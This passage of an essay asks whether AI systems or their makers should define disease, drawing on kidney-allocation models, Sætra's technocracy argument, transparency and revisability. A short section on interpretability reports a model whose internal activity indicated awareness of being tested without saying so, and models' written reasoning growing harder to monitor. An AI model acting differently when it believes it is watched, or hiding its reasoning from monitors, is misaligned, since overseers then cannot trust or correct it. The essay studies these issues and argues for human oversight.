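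Meier and colleagues suggest using METHAD to train students or to give families informal guidance. They do not propose replacing ethics committees, and they do not intend METHAD to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future. But they say machines might one day replace human ethical decision-making in some settings, such as emergencies with too many urgent decisions for people to make.

### Modelling what people would think if they knew more

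Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote *Moral AI*, and Joshua Skorburg describe another method in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They start with a surgeon who told them about a phone call at three in the morning. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes, half asleep and without patients' charts, to choose who would get the kidney. An AI system could help such a surgeon by predicting what she would decide if she were rested, informed and unbiased. They propose building one in six steps:

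1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should, and should not, affect who gets a kidney.
2. Clarify the answers, add features that moral theories treat as important, and ask new participants to check the list.
3. Show people pairs of patients in which these features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. They may choose to flip a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices.
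5. Correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias.
6. Combine the individual models into a model of the group.

The corrections would come from experiments. Researchers can compare the choices of people who know more about transplants with those of people who know less, and estimate how the less informed would choose if they learned the same facts. The idea comes from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could reduce bias by hiding features that most participants say should not count, such as race, though a patient's post code may still reveal them.

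A panel could use the same method for the leukaemia threshold, but each correction would require somebody to decide what an informed person should hear. Hearing Allen's story would probably lead people to favour a higher threshold, while hearing from a patient who was glad of an early warning might lead them to favour a lower one, and both stories are true and relevant.

Someone also has to choose how to combine the models. Suppose the corrected models of five people give thresholds of 5, 5, 5, 10 and 20 billion cells. The most common answer is 5 billion, but the average is 9 billion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that there are several ways to combine people's views and that it is not clear which is best.

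They claim only that the result would be evidence of the moral truth, not the moral truth itself. They also do not want the system to replace doctors, and write that "the doctor still has to decide." If the system disagreed with the surgeon, she would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague.

Sinnott-Armstrong later helped test one of the method's assumptions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Half treated at least some features in ways that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as considering a patient's age only above a certain point. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight.

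Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but talking about the decision changed some of the interviewees' preferences, which is a problem for any model of people's existing preferences. A system could try to predict how such conversations would change people's preferences, but researchers would need to hold many of these conversations to check its predictions.

### Better by whose standard

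Automated systems already outperform people at some tasks. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research in which AI systems made better diagnoses than many doctors, and notes that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Researchers can check a diagnosis against later tests, and a bail decision against whether the defendant returned for trial. They would need a similar check to say that a system is better at defining a disease.

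Agreement with experts is the easiest standard to use, but it cannot show that a system is better than the experts. If METHAD disagreed with a textbook because the textbook was wrong, it would still lose a mark.

Chandak and colleagues instead asked whether models' priorities fell within the range found among doctors. They labelled each option in their dilemmas according to whether it promoted or violated four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Detaining a psychiatric patient, for example, might do good and avoid harm but violate autonomy and justice. They then calculated which weights on the four principles best explained each doctor's and each model's choices.

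Eight of the twelve models were no further from the doctors' combined priorities than 95% of individual doctors were. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the doctors. These percentages are uncertain. When other doctors relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two models, though the models furthest from the doctors were mostly the same. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

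The models were also consistent. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. In three models, rewording the dilemmas changed fewer than 9% of choices, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same wording. These models were much more consistent than the worst cases Libert and colleagues found, though both studies covered only a few kinds of decision. The third premise therefore has some support if "as well" means "like another doctor". But doctors disagree, and consistent recommendations can still be wrong.

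A similar problem is that models don't always agree with the public. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on 14 pairs of kidney patients that people had judged in an earlier study. The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when two patients differed only in their number of dependent family members, most people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. Training on a small number of human decisions brought models' choices closer to people's.

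The models in that study are old, but the same question about what counts as a mistake would apply to newer ones. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys, people disagreed about whether dependants should count at all. If a model ignored dependants, its choices would differ from the majority's but fit a principle many people accept.

Standards also differ between countries. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models on 986 questions drawn from China's regulations on reproductive medicine. They concluded that current models were unreliable and unsafe for giving such advice on their own, though the models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, are no longer current. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could apply China's rules, and a country with different rules might consider the same answers wrong.

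A defender of delegation can avoid much of this dispute by choosing standards that people on all sides accept. Most would agree, whatever they think leukaemia is, that a panel should estimate the harms of a new definition, consider patients who never needed treatment and take no money from companies that profit from the result. No panel in Moynihan and colleagues' study rigorously assessed the harms, so a system that always did would improve on them in that respect, even if it weighed the harms no better. This is the most convincing version of the third premise, but it supports having the system estimate harms more than letting it make the final choice.

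But an AI system would also have conflicts of interest. It takes no speaking fees, but its developer may sell services to insurers, hospitals or drug companies. It also learns from research that companies pay for. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* cites an analysis of 132 trials in which the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when the lead investigator had financial ties to industry. Some of that difference may have innocent causes, such as companies funding the most promising drugs. Still, removing every conflicted expert from a panel, or replacing the panel with an AI system that relied on the same trials, would not remove industry's influence from the evidence.

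### The same error in every clinic

A doctor who gives too little weight to autonomy affects only her own patients, and they can ask for a second opinion. If every hospital used the same model, its priorities would affect all their patients, who would get the same opinion at a second hospital. Chandak and colleagues warn about this even for models whose priorities resemble a doctor's.

This objection is weaker for definitions than for advice, because definitions are supposed to be the same everywhere. One group's 1992 threshold for osteoporosis spread around the world without any AI. But different panels usually define different diseases, so if one panel ignores patients' anxiety and gets leukaemia wrong, another may still get osteoporosis right. A single model that defined both could make the same mistake in each. If it defined every disease, a company that learned how to influence it would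 no longer need ties to dozens of experts.

Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the twelve models' priorities differed from one another almost as much as the doctors' did, with an average distance of 0.100 for the models and 0.114 for the doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few models and doctors, that does not show the two groups were equally varied. A panel could ask several models to propose a threshold and examine any disagreement. It would still have to choose which models to ask and what to do when they disagreed, and a majority vote could hide a minority's good objection.

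A system's consistency can also hide that a question is open. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each model about the same patients 60 times, about 0.2% to 6% of its answers differed from its most common choice. About 17% of people's answers differed from the majority's. The comparison is slightly unfair, since one person asked 60 times might also be consistent. But a hospital that consulted a model twice and got the same answer might wrongly conclude that the answer was uncontroversial, whereas a committee with one dissenting member would hear the objection.

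### Letting people choose the ends and machines the means

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) comes closer to defending delegation outright. A technocracy is a government in which technical experts hold power. Sætra argues that governments should adopt the policies that best serve their society's fundamental values, and that AI may become better than people at finding such policies in some complex areas. If it does, he concludes, governments should let AI make policy in those areas. He did not think that the AI of 2020 could do this, and he says readers can ignore his argument until some system can.

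He imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People tell the box their goals, and it produces policies that achieve them better than human experts' policies do. Rigorous tests reveal no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society should use it, and considers five objections:

- People need politics to live well. Sætra replies that few citizens take much part in it now, and that they could still debate their society's values.
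- A government needs its citizens' participation to be legitimate. He answers that citizens could help to design the system and would set its goals.
- Machines cannot be moral, so they should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra thinks this would rule out many existing uses of computers, such as assisted braking in cars, and that what matters is who is responsible.
- Nobody would understand the decisions. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge policies by their results.
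- Nobody would be accountable. He suggests holding the developers responsible, or a human council that supervises the system.

Some of these replies work only for the imaginary box, because its results are assumed to be good and people therefore have little need to inspect its reasoning. Sætra accepts that real systems have makers, who may care more about profit than the public good. He therefore requires human control over fundamental values, close supervision, and a backup in case the system fails or people want to use it less.

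His division of labour could work for some definitions. Suppose that moving the threshold for osteoporosis from −2.5 to −2.0 would prevent 100 broken hips a year but give 8,000 more people a diagnosis they did not need, or 80 for each broken hip prevented. If people had decided to accept at most 50, the system would leave the threshold alone. If a better drug later doubled the number of broken hips prevented, the ratio would fall to 40, and the system would move the threshold. A panel that met once a decade might take years to do the same.

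Nearly all the ethical difficulty would be in choosing the number 50. People would also have to decide which diagnoses count as unnecessary, and whether a broken hip matters as much at ninety-five as at sixty-five. If Chang is right about hard choices, there may be no single correct trade-off between such different things. People could still choose one, as they do when they set a speed limit, and the system's work would then be mostly calculation. But if people gave the system only a general goal such as "keep people healthy", it would have to decide what "healthy" means. Sætra's defence therefore supports delegating thresholds much more than delegating the concept.

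Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he says societies always combine technocracy with democracy but warns against going "all out". A University of Oslo page about one of his talks presents the argument partly as a challenge: people who think human involvement in politics is important may need better reasons for it.

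Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, weakens a common objection to rule by algorithms. John Danaher has argued that such rule would be illegitimate because people could not understand the decisions. Volkov replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics need a new argument, but this does not show that rule by algorithms would be legitimate.

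The people who install an algorithm have obligations to patients even if the algorithm itself has none. A transplant network that adopted a formula nobody could explain would still owe its patients a reason for their place in the queue. Volkov's argument may therefore apply to the algorithm but not to the officials who delegated to it.

### From an aid to an authority

Most of these proposals are for systems that would help people decide. Meier and colleagues want to support human judgement, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to give a tired surgeon a second opinion. Showing that such a system improves people's decisions does not show that it should make the decisions itself, since people and machines may make different mistakes and do better together than either would alone. Being better at a task also does not give anyone the right to do it, as Estlund meant to show by asking "what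 makes you boss?"

An aid can still acquire authority without anyone granting it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their system to satellite navigation, which drivers often sensibly follow even against their instincts. But many drivers who rely on it stop learning the roads. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the worry that people would lose their moral skills in a similar way. They think it is exaggerated, and that making fewer moral mistakes would be worth the risk. The worry is harder to dismiss in the surgeon's case, because at three in the morning she has no time to investigate a disagreement and will probably either ignore the system or obey it.

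*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes treating an AI system's output as one piece of evidence and weighing it with everything else a person knows. This would keep people's expertise in use and give them a reason to distrust the system when other evidence points against its output. The proposal differs from Raz's view of authority, on which a directive replaces a person's own reasons.

The panel that chooses a definition is better suited to weighing all the evidence than the clinics that apply it. If every laboratory treated the leukaemia threshold as one consideration among many, two people with the same blood count could get different diagnoses. The panel could treat a system's proposed threshold as evidence, compare it with patients' testimony, and adopt, change or reject it. Laboratories would then apply the threshold the panel chose.

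*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) separates whether an AI system can have legitimate authority, which may require moral responsibility, from whether people will act as if it does. It raises the possibility that most people will be reluctant to give up important decisions completely. People can also give up a decision while still signing off on it, as Cigna's doctors seem to have done when they approved denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

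Suppose a panel carefully checks a system's first forty definitions of diseases and finds nothing wrong. Its members would be sensible to spend less time on the forty-first, and new members might never learn to define a disease themselves. The panel could still reject any definition, but eventually its members might no longer be able to tell which ones to reject.

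## What transparency and revisability must provide

A panel checking an AI system's definition of a disease could ask for the steps that turned the inputs into the definition, the values built into the system (such as a decision to use cost as a measure of need), or reasons why the definition is right, whatever steps produced it. People call all three "transparency", but a system can provide one without the others.

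The kidney equation's computation was completely public, but it did not show why a Black woman should wait longer for a transplant than a White woman with the same blood test result. By contrast, few outsiders ever saw how the hospital risk score was computed, but any buyer who asked could learn that it predicted cost.

### Reasons that need not match the computation

Some philosophers argue that people need only a justification, meaning the reasons why a decision is correct. They distinguish this from transparency about how a system reached the decision, because a system can reach a correct decision by a process that has little to do with what makes the decision correct.

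Their main example is a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably leave him with mouth ulcers and no appetite. He comes from a culture in which shared meals are central, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy them. His doctor overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. A program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group, which happens to correlate with his preferences and his risk of side effects. If the program reveals its computation, he learns that it used his ethnicity, and he might reject good advice for that reason. If it gives a justification instead, he learns that chemotherapy would stop him enjoying the meals that make his life worth living, and he can judge whether that is true.

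The doctor needs the justification too. She knows that the program is usually more reliable than she is, but she has checked her reasoning and found no mistake. She cannot work out which of them is wrong this time from the program's track record, but she can if she is reminded about the meals.

These philosophers imagine a system in which one part makes recommendations by a process nobody can follow, and another, trained on subjects such as medicine and moral philosophy, writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument may be a rationalisation that played no role in the decision. A critic could object that a program that is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons is better than one that is right 80% of the time and explains itself. The reply is that the 99% is an average. If the second program points out a decisive fact that the first missed, the first is probably wrong in this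 case.

A rationalisation can also hide bias. Suppose a bank's program rejects Black applicants with credit scores below 720 and White applicants with scores below 660. A Black applicant with a score of 680 is told he was rejected for scoring below 720, which would be a reasonable rule if the bank applied it to everyone. Defenders of justification answer that the bank should compare many decisions and need not examine how the program works. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital risk score in a similar way, by comparing the health of patients with the same score.

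The argument suits definitions in one respect, because a threshold is public and general, and a panel can test it against the evidence regardless of who or what proposed it. But a contested concept allows good arguments for incompatible answers. In the *MoReBench* study, experts who argued for opposite conclusions earned almost the same marks. A system could write equally respectable cases for leukaemia thresholds of 5 billion and 10 billion cells. A panel that read only the first would learn why 5 billion is defensible but not why it is better than 10 billion, so it should ask for the best case for each.

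People also want to know which members of a panel take money from drug companies, even if the panel's published reasons are sound, because the money may have affected which reasons the panel looked for. How developers built and trained an AI system is relevant for the same reason. If a developer trained a model to favour wide definitions of disease, each of its arguments might still pass inspection. Comparing its decisions may not reveal the bias either, because a panel may have only a few dozen definitions to compare, each for a different disease, whereas a bank checking for bias can compare thousands of loans.

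The case for justification also assumes that a person can accept or reject each recommendation. If nobody can reject a definition, a good explanation of it may comfort a patient, but she can't act on it.

### Writing down what "healthy" means

Developers make many value choices before a system produces its first result, and those choices may be missing from an argument for that result. One proposal is that developers write a short statement for each project, explaining how they understand its key concepts, how that understanding guided their decisions, and why they think those decisions were reasonable. Readers would need to be able to follow the statement, even if they disagreed with it.

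The proposal's main example is a phone app that tracks snoring, heart rate and weight, and warns users of health risks. Developers who share Boorse's view would compare each user with people of the same age and sex, and could rely mostly on biological data. They would still have to defend their choice of comparison group. People with obesity are more prone to snoring, so comparing a heavy man only with other heavy men might make his snoring look normal. They would also need a cutoff for risk, and the usual one is more than five pauses in breathing an hour.

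Other developers might define health as a person's real ability to do what a decent life requires, an idea that draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work. They would want to know whether a user is too tired to work or see friends, so they would collect far more private information. Developers who started from the WHO's definition would soon find that a phone cannot measure complete well-being, and would probably settle for whatever it can. Someone who later inspected the app's data and code could easily miss which idea of health they were based on.

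A statement like this might have exposed the flaw in the hospital risk score. The manufacturer would have had to write "We use expected cost as a measure of need" and give a reason, and a nurse could have objected without knowing any statistics. The proposal's supporters concede that developers may not know or give their real reasons, but they think the statement is still useful because readers can ask whether the stated reasons are good.

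Language models pose a harder problem because nobody chooses their concept of health the way the app's developers choose the cutoff of five pauses. A model's developers can document what they were aiming for but not exactly what they got. *Transparency As Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2019) usefully proposes that developers explain what goals a system serves and provide a measure of how far it achieves them. For a language model, the measure would matter more than the explanation. A panel could ask the model about pregnancy, old age, osteoporosis and early blood cancers, and publish the pattern in its answers.

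Disclosing a system's values does not help a patient who rejects them. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) considers IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. She warns that if such systems contain fixed and hidden values, medicine could move back towards paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for their patients. She wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's values and goals. Such a system could recommend palliative care to the man who most values shared meals, and chemotherapy to a woman with the same cancer who wants to see her daughter graduate.

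Definitions are harder to adapt to each patient's values, because laboratories need a common threshold. Doctors could keep one threshold for everyone and let each patient's values determine what happens next, such as how often to repeat the blood test. That would meet McDougall's demand in the clinic, but it would not have helped Peter Allen with his insurers, who cared about the name of his condition and not his values.

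### Whether machines should explain more than people do

Nobody can observe the computations behind a doctor's or committee member's judgment either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who demand to inspect an algorithm's inner workings may be asking for more than any human provides. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A loan officer, for example, may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely give his income as the reason.

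According to Zerilli and colleagues, people expect practical reasons from one another, usually a few sentences about which consideration was decisive and why. Higher courts review judges' decisions on this basis without knowing what happened in the judges' brains. Such reasons explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should generally take a similar form, and that long technical accounts can make a decision harder to understand.

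Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard in which people should normally demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people. They discuss the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane. Engineers can also redesign software more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do.

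They add that some programs have no reasons that anyone could report. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a complicated formula combining the colours of several pixels, and that formula may not correspond to any belief people could put into words. Another program could offer a simpler explanation, for example that the animal has four legs, but nobody could confirm that it matched what the network had computed. Zerilli wrote in a later paper that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough, but also considered when people need deeper ones, so the two sides may not disagree much.

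Both kinds of explanation are useful in defining disease. A panel can judge a proposed threshold by the reasons for it, but finding out why a definition went wrong usually requires examining its design. The stated reason for including race in the kidney equation was that it made estimates more accurate on average, but researchers had to examine the formula to work out which patients it had kept off the transplant waiting list, and for how long.

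In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the case against holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than humans. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If two hospitals keep equally bad records, both should improve them. Expert panels could also remove much of their secrecy without anyone learning more about the brain, by publishing their minutes, their votes and the options they rejected. Many of the demands people make of AI would be reasonable to make of panels too.

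In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that AI systems should be compared with experts instead of ordinary people. Families rightly leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane, though they could not follow the reasoning behind the warning. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that they can trust a system, and that they may sometimes be able to establish trust in other ways. Forecasters earn trust because people can see whether the predicted hurricanes arrive. A system could earn trust similarly by predicting broken hips, but no event would show that 10 billion cells was the right threshold for calling a condition leukaemia.

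### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and researchers can now translate some of it into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the original model's activity in English, and a second copy to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The training rewarded accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions had to carry information about the original activity.

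Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped uncover cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, though its answers never mentioned this. But the method's training did not explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and a health panel would have to do the same.

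According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was for years to understand a model's mechanisms completely, by breaking the model into parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026 the team was concentrating on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

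The need for these tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A panel that relied on what a model wrote before proposing a threshold could miss much of what led to the proposal.

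Tools that describe a model's internal activity could help a panel detect improper influence. Suppose a model proposes a strict definition of a disease, and the tool's description refers repeatedly to an insurer's costs, which the model's written answer never mentions. The panel would have good reason to investigate. If the description contained nothing suspicious, that would be weaker evidence that there was no improper influence, because the tool might have missed something. Even a perfect description would not show whether the definition was a good one.

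### A right to revise and the means to use it

People have a formal right to revise a definition if the rules allow somebody to change it. The right is effective only if they can discover that the definition is wrong, agree on a replacement, pay for the change and reach the people whom the old definition harmed. American transplant programmes always had some formal way to adopt a different kidney equation, but correcting the problem effectively required a task force, a national ban, a search of every waiting list and more than 21,000 individual adjustments.

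How fast people can correct a system's faulty definitions may matter more than how often the system gets definitions right. Suppose two systems each produce 100 definitions, and each faulty definition mislabels 1,000 people a year. The first system gets two definitions wrong, and people take ten years to correct each, so 20,000 people are mislabeled. The second gets five wrong, but people correct each after one year, so it mislabels 5,000 people and does a quarter of the harm.

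Definitions can also change too quickly. If a panel changed the leukaemia threshold every few months, a man with 8 billion cells per litre might receive the diagnosis, lose it and receive it again. Laboratories, insurers and patients need definitions that last long enough to plan around. But definitions also tend to last for reasons unrelated to their merits.

Medical records make a diagnostic definition hard to revise. If laboratories adopted a leukaemia threshold of 10 billion tomorrow, a computer could re-sort all their stored blood counts overnight, but it could not retrieve the letters, insurance forms and job applications that already mentioned the old diagnosis. Disease registries would show a sudden fall in leukaemia caused by the new definition, much as the number of Americans counted as having high blood pressure jumped when that definition changed in 2017. Researchers would have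 to keep using the old definition alongside the new one to follow any real trend.

Contracts give some people a reason to want the old definition kept. Suppose a woman has paid for years for insurance that covers leukaemia. If a panel raises the diagnostic threshold a month before her diagnosis, she may get nothing, even though her blood and her premiums are the same. She would have good reason to oppose a change that would have helped Allen.

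*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) lists the purposes that a single disease category has traditionally served: diagnosis, prognosis, communication, research, regulation, payment and the choice of treatment. Revising a category for one purpose risks disrupting the others. Germenis thinks that precision medicine, which groups patients by features such as their genes or predicted response to a drug, is separating these purposes. That could make revision easier, because doctors could change which patients receive a drug without changing who counts as ill for an insurer. But it would also give people many more definitions to keep track of.

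People can change to fit a category, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. If calling addiction a disease leads people with addictions to stop trying to control them, researchers who study those people will find that they have little control, which seems to confirm the definition. An AI system could strengthen the loop if its developers retrain it on records that contain its own earlier diagnoses, because it will learn from them as though they were independent evidence.

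### Losing the expertise to object

A panel with the time, money and authority to change a definition also needs members who can recognise a bad one. Germenis reviews how doctors who work with AI may lose skills because they get less practice, trust the machine too much or only check its output. Trainees who use AI from the start may never acquire those skills. In one randomised trial he describes, doctors with access to a language model did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone did better than both groups. The trial suggests that people may add little when they supervise a capable system, though it does not show that the doctors had lost any skill.

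His own argument concerns a different loss, which he calls "ontological deskilling". A doctor can keep all her skills and find they no longer apply, because the diseases she learned to recognise have been split, merged or replaced. If a system divides leukaemia into twelve groups by molecular patterns and predicted risk, a haematologist who spent thirty years learning to recognise the old disease may have no idea whether the seventh group is well defined. The group may predict who will respond to a drug without corresponding to anything she could observe in a patient or explain to him.

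This kind of loss would need a different test. A hospital can find out whether doctors have lost skills through disuse by taking away the software and seeing how they manage. To find out whether their skills still fit, it has to ask them to explain why patients who once shared a diagnosis now belong to separate groups. Germenis wants doctors to learn to use disease categories well while remembering that people made them for several purposes and can change them. He argues his case without measuring the problem, so it is unclear how common it is. But the problem directly affects revisability, because going back to an old definition is hard once nobody has trained with it.

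### Conditions for using AI in ethical deliberation

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, tries to design a procedure that keeps people in charge while using AI's speed. He sets five conditions:

- Identifiable people supply the decisive value premises and endorse the final justification.
- AI helps only to find and draft options, and its output has no independent weight as a reason.
- Each proposal takes the form of a clear, step-by-step procedure that people can check before they judge it.
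- A committee of people accepts, rejects or amends the proposal without AI, and records its members' reasons and any dissent.
- Whoever adopts the proposal must monitor the results, and must revise or revoke it if they depart from the expectations that justified it.

For the leukaemia threshold, a few experts might ask a model to weigh early warning and peace of mind equally and draft several rules. A separate committee, whose members had not worked with the model, would choose one and defend it with its own argument. Laboratories would then apply a fixed number, so the model's sensitivity to wording could affect only which options the committee saw.

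Rivelli's second condition is the most debatable. He argues that a model trained on moral writing is exposed to many rival theories and cannot choose between them unless people build a choice into it. This shows that a model's values depend on people, but a medical student's values do too. If a low threshold will cause people to lose their life insurance, that is a reason against the threshold, even if the argument first came from a model. The condition may make little practical difference, since a committee that found a model's argument convincing could make the same argument itself.

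The last condition is valuable because it turns a right to revise into a duty. A committee would have to write down its expectations in advance, for example that no more than 2% of people just below the new threshold would need treatment within five years. If 6% did, it would have to reconsider the threshold. But results can only show whether predictions were right, and no failed forecast led psychiatrists to remove homosexuality from the DSM. The duty should therefore also apply when people raise serious objections to a definition that is working as planned.

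### Whether a revisable authority can be final

The argument for delegation depends on people being able to see a system's reasons and change its results, so it cannot justify giving the system final authority, however capable the system becomes. The system's authority is not final if people can overturn its definitions, and letting only the system revise them would remove the safeguard that made delegation acceptable.

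An AI system could re-examine every definition each night, while panels may leave one alone for decades, so a defender of final authority might argue that the system could be a safer reviser than any panel. The system would probably be good at catching errors of fact, such as a threshold that a new trial had undermined, but it would be worse at catching errors in the standards it used for the review. If the early version of METHAD, the clinical ethics algorithm, had reviewed its own advice, it would have weighed competent patients' objections the same way that led it to override them.

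Adding a second AI system to review the first would still leave final authority with AI. If the reviewer could overrule the original system, the reviewer would have that authority. If neither could act without the other, they would share it, and people would have no remedy for a mistake that both made.

Human institutions face a similar problem, and people still give some of them the last word. But supreme court judges retire, and their successors may overturn old rulings. A hospital could copy this arrangement by appointing an AI system for five years and then deciding whether to keep it, but then the hospital would have the last word.

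Finality comes in degrees. A threshold set by an AI system might stand unless two-thirds of a panel voted against it. The system's decision about whether a patient gets a bed tonight might be final, even though the hospital could change the rule next week. Either arrangement would give the system real authority and still leave people a safeguard.

This reply shows that a system can have some authority without having absolute authority. But whatever makes a system harder to overrule also makes its mistakes harder to correct. More finality may be worthwhile when people need an answer quickly and can repair most errors later. It is harder to justify for a definition of disease, which may affect millions of people and leave traces in their records for life. If nobody can overrule the system at all, the original objection applies in full.

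An AI system's definitions can also become more final without anyone intending it. After ten years, a panel may still be able to reject a definition by majority vote under the rules, but by then insurers may have written the definition into their contracts, and the members who knew how to draft an alternative may have retired. A hospital that delegates definitions to the system could watch for this by recording how long each correction takes and how often the panel rejects a proposal. It could also ask the panel to define one disease a year without the system. Failure would show that the hospital's right to overrule the system had become largely formal.

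## Who is entitled to decide what health means

A hospital that can still overrule its AI system has kept control over what counts as healthy, but its patients have not. The hospital's managers chose the system, and no patient voted for the company that built it. This suggests a second argument against giving AI systems or their makers the final say over health. The argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if a system judged as well as the best committee.

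### Keeping the question public

A definition of health affects how people live, what they can claim and what others expect of them, so choosing one is partly a public decision. In a democracy, people make such decisions through open debate. When a company builds a definition into its software and an insurer installs the software, they make the decision where outsiders can neither see it nor take part, even if they choose well.

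Suppose two programs predict heart disease equally accurately. One uses body mass index, and doctors who rely on it will talk to patients about food and exercise. The other uses housing, schooling and transport, and its results suggest that the city council should act. A health service cannot choose between them on accuracy, because the choice is partly about whose job it is to prevent heart disease. Similarly, when governments judge the economy by its total output, environmental damage and extreme inequality can go undiscussed.

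The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that citizens' values conflict in ways no procedure can remove, and that a democracy should let people express these conflicts as opponents rather than enemies. She calls such politics "agonistic", from the Greek word for a contest. Her view implies that even a better-informed AI system should not try to settle the dispute over whether addiction is a disease. If a company settled it by releasing software that gave only one answer, people who disagreed would have nobody to argue with.

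Laboratories still need a threshold while the dispute goes on. That is compatible with Mouffe's view if people treat the threshold as the dispute's current result. People who lose a vote on a tax pay it and keep campaigning against it, and doctors can likewise apply a threshold they hope to change.

The argument also appeals to epistemic agency, people's ability to form and revise their beliefs through their own reasoning and discussion with others. Gay activists exercised it when they challenged the psychiatrists who had classified homosexuality as a disorder. They knew which organisation had published the classification, and they could respond to its reasons. If the classification had existed only as a pattern in a commercial model's answers, they might have struggled to identify what they were challenging.

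Most people never help to define a disease, and they lose little by trusting a doctor about what their blood count means. Epistemic agency therefore cannot require everyone to take part in every definition. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that anyone affected by a definition should be able to find out how it was chosen, dispute it and get an answer.

That requirement does not exclude AI. If a legislature, after a long public debate, asked an AI system to set diagnostic thresholds and kept the right to revoke that power, the public would be exercising its authority. The democratic argument would still apply to an irrevocable grant, which would bind later citizens who had no say, and to a company whose staff chose a definition by hand and hid it. AI makes the problem worse mainly because one company's choice can affect far more people, and because the company may be unable to say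 exactly what it has chosen.

### Objectivity as a matter of procedure

The philosopher Anne-Marie Gagné-Julien thinks disease can be defined both scientifically and through public debate. In *Beyond Conceptual Analysis* (2024), she rejects naturalism and argues that philosophers should ask what "disease" ought to mean. She wants them to answer under the rules of "social objectivity", an idea she takes from Anna Alexandrova. A concept shaped by values can be objective in this sense, provided that people with different values have had a real opportunity to criticise those values.

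Gagné-Julien (2022) argues that the DSM's concept of mental disorder would be more objective if the manual's revision process became more inclusive, more transparent and more open to criticism from different groups. A naturalist would say that only the facts about malfunction can make the concept more objective.

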